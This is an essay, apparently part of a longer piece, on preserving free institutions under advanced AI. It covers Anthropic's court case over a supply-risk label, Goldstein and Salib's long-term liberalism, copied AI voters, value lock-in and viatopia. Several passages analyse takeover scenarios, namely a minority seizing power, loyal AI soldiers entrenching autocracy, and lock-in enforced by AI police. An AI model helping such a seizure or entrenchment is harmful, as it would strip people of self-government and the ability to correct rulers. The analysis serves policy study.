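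On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argued the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands. On 20 November, Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

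The rulings also describe how much power a supplier has. Lin found that Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract, and that the company could neither enforce them nor see how the military used Claude. The appeals court replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training. Both can be true, because Anthropic could not have stopped the NSA from tracking the rally-goers with a model it already had, but it might have trained the next model to refuse.

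That possibility creates a legal problem for law-following AI. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might alter a product so that it fails to perform, whatever the motive. On that reading, a developer that trained its model to refuse unlawful surveillance could be excluded if the department considered the surveillance lawful. A refusal also achieves little when other suppliers will do the work, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many. Congress could address both problems by requiring the same refusals in every AI system the government buys. Elected legislators would then set the limits, and a president could not avoid them by changing suppliers.

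## Could free institutions be carried into the far future, and should they be made permanent?

Rules that legislators write for AI today could still be in force when people live for centuries and share their countries with AI systems that have aims of their own. Goldstein and Salib argue that markets and democratic government, including the separation of powers, would still be the best arrangement then, a view they call long-term liberalism. They ask which institutions are most likely to lead to a good future, and don't try to describe the best possible one, because reasonable people disagree about what it would contain.

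In one illustration, people and AI systems live on a vast number of planets. Some planets govern themselves with little outside help, and layers of federation connect them. The more territory a layer covers, the less it requires of its members, and the widest layer sets only the ground rules for peace. This resembles Madison's "double security" with many more levels, and it leaves a great deal for communities to decide.

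Goldstein and Salib begin their historical argument with Karl Marx, who saw that early factories held down wages and concentrated wealth, and expected a crisis to follow. In the industrial democracies, wages rose instead, and voters created welfare states. Goldstein and Salib think pessimists about AI repeat Marx's mistake by projecting a harmful trend without allowing for how institutions will respond. But workers won many of those reforms through strikes and the threat of revolution, and full automation would weaken both.

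Goldstein and Salib defend markets against the idea that AI could plan an economy centrally. Even a planner that could process all the available data would lack some of the information it needs, because that information does not exist until people face a choice. A shopper may not know whether she would give up a holiday for a better kitchen until she sees both prices. Goldstein and Salib accept that an efficient market can leave wealth very unequal, and rely on taxes and transfers to correct this. Their case for markets therefore depends on a government that answers to the people who need the transfers.

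### Which arguments for democracy survive advanced AI?

Goldstein and Salib consider five standard arguments for democracy. They think AI would weaken the argument about information. They expect the arguments about error correction and compromise to become stronger, and those about public goods and credible promises to hold up reasonably well.

Elections can combine what many people know. If each voter has a 55 percent chance of recognising the better of two policies, and all judge independently, a majority of 101 voters is right 84 percent of the time and a majority of 1,001 is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Goldstein and Salib expect this benefit to shrink as technology makes individual predictions more accurate, because a majority vote can improve little on an adviser who is almost always right. AI could even make majorities less accurate. If all 1,001 voters follow one AI model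 that is right 90 percent of the time, the majority is also right only 90 percent of the time, even though each voter is much better informed.

Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why public goods would stop being cheaper than bribes for leaders who need millions of supporters. But in an interview about their paper, they also discussed how loyal AI officials and soldiers could make autocracy more competitive by removing rulers' need for a coalition of human supporters to stay in power.

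The argument about credible promises depends on the rich fearing a revolt, and Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether technology will make revolt harder or easier. They add that more destructive weapons make peaceful ways of settling disputes more valuable. This gives everyone a reason to want democracy, but a ruler who fears nobody still has no reason to grant it.

Error correction matters more in their view because people will be less certain which policies are good, and because bad rulers may last longer. Sometimes a dictatorship that voters cannot remove ends when the dictator dies. Francisco Franco ruled Spain from 1939 until he died in November 1975, and Spaniards voted in free elections in June 1977. Better medicine could keep such a ruler alive for centuries. However, elections correct only mistakes that people can undo, such as a bad tax. Voters could not recall a fleet of self-copying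 spacecraft that had already left to claim other stars.

The far future may also contain enhanced humans, digital copies of human minds and AI systems with many different designs. Goldstein and Salib think their wide range of goals would make voting, bargaining and minority rights more valuable. It might also make them harder to sustain. Mittal and Weingast argued that constitutions last when they keep the stakes of politics low, and groups with very little in common may find it harder to accept each other's victories.

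### Would a benevolent takeover be worth the risk?

Goldstein and Salib give an example of why letting a wise minority take over could be a bad bet, even for people who think democracy will waste most of the future's potential. In their example, the best physically possible future is worth 100. A small group with good morals could seize power, end democracy and steer society indefinitely, which would be worth 50 if it worked but has only a 20 percent chance of working. Keeping markets and democracy would be worth 45 for certain. The takeover is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 on average, less than a quarter of the value of keeping markets and democracy.

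They chose these numbers to illustrate a way of reasoning, not as estimates. The first two rows below use their figures, and the others change one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Average value of the takeover | Average value of the liberal path |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 10 | 45 |
| The liberal path is worth only 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Liberal institutions have only a 20 percent chance of surviving, and their collapse leaves nothing of value | 10 | 9 |
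| A failed takeover returns society to the liberal path | 46 | 45 |
| A failed takeover leaves a tyranny worth −20 | −6 | 45 |

If failure is worth nothing, the takeover would need a 90 percent chance of success to match the certain 45 from leaving democracy alone. If a failed plot did no damage, even a 20 percent chance would make the takeover slightly better. The comparison therefore depends on what happens after a failure, and real failures tend to do damage. After part of Turkey's army attempted a coup in July 2016, the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, and the following April voters narrowly approved a much stronger presidency.

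The assumption that liberal institutions will certainly survive is just as important. Someone who expects them to collapse anyway gives up little by gambling, so pessimism about democracy can be used to argue for ending it. The 20 percent also has to be the chance that the plotters win, that they are as good as they believe they are, and that they or their successors remain so indefinitely with nobody able to remove them.

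### What if someone could copy voters?

Goldstein and Salib would rather extend the vote to AI systems with values of their own than hand government over to a superintelligent AI. But a company could then add voters in seconds by copying an AI system whose politics it had chosen. Human electorates do not have this problem, because a child takes many years to reach voting age and may then vote against her parents.

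Suppose a party loses an election by 52 million votes to 48 million. If each new AI voter costs $10, the party could reverse the result for a little over $40 million, less than some US Senate races have cost. Whoever could buy the most computing power would win. Leaders would then have little reason to provide public goods for human voters or keep promises to them.

Goldstein and Salib compare this to the old danger of a tyrannical majority and suggest several remedies. The law could deny the vote to AI systems that merely carry out a person's wishes, because they would only duplicate that person's vote. Systems with their own preferences could vote, but the law could cap their combined share or limit how many copies anyone can make. It could also require new systems to vary randomly in their politics, or require their creators to give them basic liberal values.

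Each remedy leaves a way to cheat. Denying the vote to obedient systems requires a test of whether a system's opinions are its own, and owners would have an incentive to help their systems pass. A cap does not stop AI systems from voting as a bloc. If their votes counted for 20 percent of the total and all went to one candidate, they could overturn any lead of less than 25 percentage points among human voters. No American presidential candidate has won the popular vote by that much in the past hundred years.

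Random variation guards against blocs better, because a party that paid for a million new voters could not count on their support. But someone would have to run the lottery and decide what range of opinions it covered. Requiring liberal values would give the government more control, because it would choose some of the beliefs of the people who elect it. A governing party might also define those values to suit itself.

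Goldstein and Salib think many of these rules would have to be in the constitution, where ordinary majorities could not change them. Legislators would probably need to adopt them before AI systems could vote in large numbers, since an electorate that included millions of copies might never agree to a cap. The rules would therefore bind voters who do not yet exist.

### How could an institution last for millions of years?

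Constitutions have changed partly because the people who enforce them die and their successors want different things. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI able to do people's mental work could remove this source of change. They argued that it would then be technically possible for an institution to preserve detailed values and pursue them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They used "lock-in" to mean a state in which values or institutions become practically impossible to change, and they did not claim that it would be desirable.

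The institution would first need a record of its values that never decays. Computers can copy digital information exactly and use the copies to repair one another. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of damage every year, and the computers then restore whichever version most copies share. A single copy would last about a century on average. With nine copies, the chance that most are damaged in the same year is about one in 80 million. This works only if the copies fail independently, and it cannot repair a mistake in the original.

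The meaning of a text can change even if its wording is perfectly preserved, as happened when new judges reinterpreted El Salvador's ban on consecutive terms. The institution could therefore store AI systems that understood what its founders wanted, or even digital simulations of the founders' minds, and consult them in every dispute. Restarting them from the stored version would stop their opinions from drifting.

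Other AI systems would then put the values into practice. This depends on solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their designers intend. Nobody can do this yet. If somebody could, trusted systems might test each new generation of AI before giving it any power, so that later generations would be loyal too.

The institution would also have to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it has uncontested economic and military dominance and that its AI police and soldiers will not join a rebellion. Settling many star systems would protect it from natural disasters, because no single disaster could reach them all. An equally powerful alien civilisation could still threaten it.

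### Can divided power prevent lock-in?

Goldstein and Salib object that assuming a dominant institution leaves out the most important question, which is how any institution could become dominant. None has ever had that much power, and elections, divided powers and individual rights exist to stop anyone from getting it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that most of the world's powers might agree to create such an institution, perhaps to enforce a bargain between groups with different values. Goldstein and Salib see no clear reason why groups in a free society would accept this when contracts, laws and elections already let them make commitments of varying strength and duration.

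In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor wanted the vote because the rich could easily break weaker promises. Rival powers might want an unbreakable bargain for the same reason. Suppose two powers are equally likely to win a war that would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. Fighting is worth 40 percent of the total to each of them on average, and an equal division is worth 50 percent. If one of them expects to fall behind later, it will prefer a permanent division to one its rival can reopen.

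Checks inside a country also do little to stop that country from dominating others. By 1928 all adults in Britain could vote on equal terms, yet the British government ruled hundreds of millions of Indians who had no power to dismiss it. A democracy with a large enough lead in AI could rule outsiders in the same way while its courts and elections worked normally at home.

A government might be able to lock in its rule without dominating the world. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 without dominating its neighbours, and the country's nuclear weapons now discourage anyone from removing the family from power. Several governments with obedient AI could each make their rule permanent and leave the others alone.

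Goldstein and Salib make a related argument about space, in reply to MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry that whoever reached its resources first might keep them indefinitely. They argue that neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today, despite enormous early leads. Owners traded, competitors found substitutes, and the American government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. The breakup worked because the company had no army and its refineries were within reach of American courts, whereas an owner in another star system might be out of reach.

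The objection still shows that lock-in depends on politics as well as engineering. Having several centres of power makes it harder for one to become dominant, but only if they survive the period in which AI removes many of the checks they relied on.

### Does any generation have the right to bind the next?

If free institutions could last for millions of years, people who value freedom might want to make them permanent. Schmidt (2023), in *The Freedom of Future People*, argues that liberals should care about freedom in the far future as well as their own. He also thinks that factual and moral uncertainty gives people concerned with the far future a reason to be liberals. Making rights permanent might protect future people, but it would also take decisions away from them.

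Jefferson thought permanent laws unjust. "The earth belongs in usufruct to the living", he wrote to Madison from Paris in September 1789, meaning that each generation may use the earth but does not own it. He thought constitutions and laws should expire automatically after nineteen years, because mortality tables implied that more than half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead by then. Enforcing a constitution for longer was "an act of force, and not of right". He anticipated the reply that later generations could repeal old laws, but thought bribery, faction and unequal representation would often prevent them.

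Madison replied in February 1790 that a government with an expiry date would lose the respect that comes with age. If the parties could not agree on a new one in time, there might be no government. Property would lose value as each deadline approached, because owners could not know which of their rights would survive it. He also argued that the living owe something for what the dead have built, so they might fairly inherit the debts of a war that benefited them. He treated people as consenting to any law they could have repealed but left in force.

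New York has a milder version of Jefferson's plan. Every twenty years the state asks voters whether to hold a convention to revise its constitution. In 2017 more than four in five voted no, and the existing constitution stayed in force. This gives each generation a chance to object without the gap between constitutions that Madison feared.

If half of all adults could expect to live another 500 years, Jefferson's rule would allow a constitution to last that long, and people born under it might remain a minority for centuries. Goldstein and Salib expect long-lived people to take more care of the distant future because they will have to live in it, but those people would also still be alive to defend their own privileges.

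Making a constitutional rule permanent can entrench an injustice. In early 1861, as southern states seceded, Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Lincoln said in his inaugural address that he had no objection to making this protection "express and irrevocable". A few states ratified the amendment, but the war ended its prospects, and in December 1865 a different amendment abolished slavery. If machines had been enforcing the 1861 amendment as intended, abolition would have counted as a breach of the constitution.

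But error correction needs some entrenchment to protect it. If a majority cancels the next election, no later majority can vote to reverse that mistake. Germany's 1949 constitution therefore forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, although the German people may still freely decide to replace it with a new constitution. This blocks the quick, lawful route to dictatorship that Hitler used in 1933.

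Each additional permanent rule also raises the chance of entrenching a mistake. If drafters have a 90 percent chance of being right about each of ten rules, and their mistakes are independent, they have a 35 percent chance of being right about all ten. The best candidates for entrenchment are the few rules that help people find and reverse other mistakes, such as regular elections and a free press. Even those rules need room for revision, since Appenzell's assembly met regularly for centuries without letting women vote.

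### Viatopia and the long reflection

*Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, suggests aiming for a society that is well placed to choose its future. He calls this viatopia, an intermediate state on track for a future close to the best possible, whatever that turns out to be. He compares the approach to lost travellers climbing to higher ground so they can see more. A viatopia might have great wealth, little risk of catastrophe, ways to avoid war and debates in which better arguments tend to win. It would keep many options open but be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn it, so the proposal includes some entrenchment.

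MacAskill rejects detailed blueprints for an ideal society because earlier generations were confident in theirs and were wrong. He also doubts that solving urgent problems one at a time, as Popper recommended, will be enough. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans in every field, would bring many huge problems at once, and governments would need a way to decide which to address first. For example, they would have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to become wiser and safer.

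Goldstein and Salib call such proposals "faint-hearted" liberalism, because they sound liberal in general terms but could require illiberal measures in practice. They note that many of MacAskill's concrete proposals are liberal, including guarding against AI-enabled coups and giving citizens access to AI advisers. They are concerned about his formal definition, under which a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. In their takeover example, the liberal path is worth 45 and never qualifies as a viatopia, while the takeover might. They are unsure which one a believer in viatopia should choose.

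The definition does not require maximising the chance of crossing the halfway line, so a believer could choose the liberal path without contradiction. In the notes to Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, another version of the essay, MacAskill counts the whole history of a society as part of an outcome. Someone could therefore also hold that a future brought about by a dictator is never close to the best, however kindly he rules. Counting history in this way permits people to reject the takeover but does not require them to. MacAskill wrote the notes months before Goldstein and Salib's paper appeared.

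The long reflection is an older idea from MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then debate what a good life is before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill once thought this might be worth spending many centuries on. Goldstein and Salib point out that an economy growing at 3 percent a year becomes more than 360 times larger in two centuries. A society that wanted to finish thinking before everything changed would have to stop growing, and they wonder whether that would mean banning space settlement and AI development. They also ask what supporters of the long reflection want to add if it only means the debate that free societies already have.

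In his 2026 essay, MacAskill partly answers the complaint about growth. With superintelligent help, he writes, the reflection might not take long, so viatopia need not include a long pause. Goldstein and Salib raise another difficulty, which follows from such fast reflection. Suppose an AI system does millions of years' worth of thinking in an hour and reaches conclusions that most people reject. Forcing people to obey would be illiberal, but if the system could only argue its case, it might persuade hardly anyone.

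A pause could also be narrower than Goldstein and Salib suppose. The countries active in Antarctica agreed in 1959 not to pursue new territorial claims there, and in 1991 they agreed to ban mining. The mining ban has no end date, but from 2048 any of the treaty's voting members can call for a conference to review it. Economic growth continued elsewhere. Free governments could similarly agree to postpone claims to other star systems and set a date for review. Enforcing that agreement would be much harder, because a single spacecraft that left early might be impossible to catch.

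### How much time do institutions have?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society but expect it to do so only as fast as people and organisations change. AI may find new drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials take years. They consider existing institutions an important source of stability, but in need of serious reform. They think the useful question about drug trials is how to make them faster without making them less safe, and they want similar attention given to other institutions that slow AI's effects.

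Electricity spread in this way. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about half the power in American factories by around 1920, partly because owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, because calling a technology normal does not mean its effects are small.

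Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They still expect AI to improve quickly and do not dismiss the possibility that it will automate its own development. If they are right about the pace of change, countries will have time to test rules for AI voters or automated police, find their flaws and revise them. That would be a strong reason not to make any early version permanent.

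But some organisations change faster than others. A hospital has to satisfy regulators before it uses a new drug, while a ruler who wants to replace his guards with machines may need nobody's approval. The legislatures and courts that are supposed to restrain him could be among the slowest to change. A delay of several decades would also be brief compared with the periods Finnveden and colleagues discuss, so it would help mainly if people used it to strengthen those institutions.

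### Beings without a vote

Most of the beings that governments affect cannot vote. Farmers and slaughterhouses worldwide kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many after a life in close confinement. Error correction does little for these animals because they cannot vote against a government that fails them, as people whose taps run dry can, and the voters who could act for hens pay less for eggs because of how farmers keep them.

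Voters sometimes protect animals. In 2018 about 63 percent of California's voters approved a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces. But in 2022 about 63 percent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to phase out factory farming. In both places the animals' treatment depended on the good will of the majority, so in Pettit's terms they had masters, whether kind or not.

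Goldstein and Salib claim that locked-in values might do less harm than others fear, because efficient markets and democratic government can improve welfare even if people are selfish and their values never change. A serious problem for this claim is that markets respond to buyers and elections respond to voters, so they offer little to anyone who is neither. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that lock-in is more worrying if welfare consists of something other than satisfied preferences, such as pleasure. On that view, an animal's suffering would matter even though prices and votes don't reflect it.

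Representatives can speak for people who cannot vote, but voters and politicians decide whether those representatives stay. In 2008 Hungary's parliament appointed a commissioner to defend the interests of future generations. In 2011 Orbán's party passed a constitution that ended the independent office and left its work to a deputy of the general ombudsman.

Digital minds would make the problem harder, because nobody knows whether AI systems can suffer. Giving votes to billions of systems that feel nothing could destroy human self-government for no benefit, but denying votes to systems that do feel could leave most of a country's population under the control of a human minority. Goldstein and Salib leave the right voting rule open partly because it depends on whether AI systems have welfare. Until there is better evidence, a cap on AI votes that later legislators can revise seems safer than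 a permanent one. Under a permanent cap, AI systems that could suffer would be in the position of Appenzell's women, except that no outside court could overrule the institution enforcing the cap if it dominated the world.
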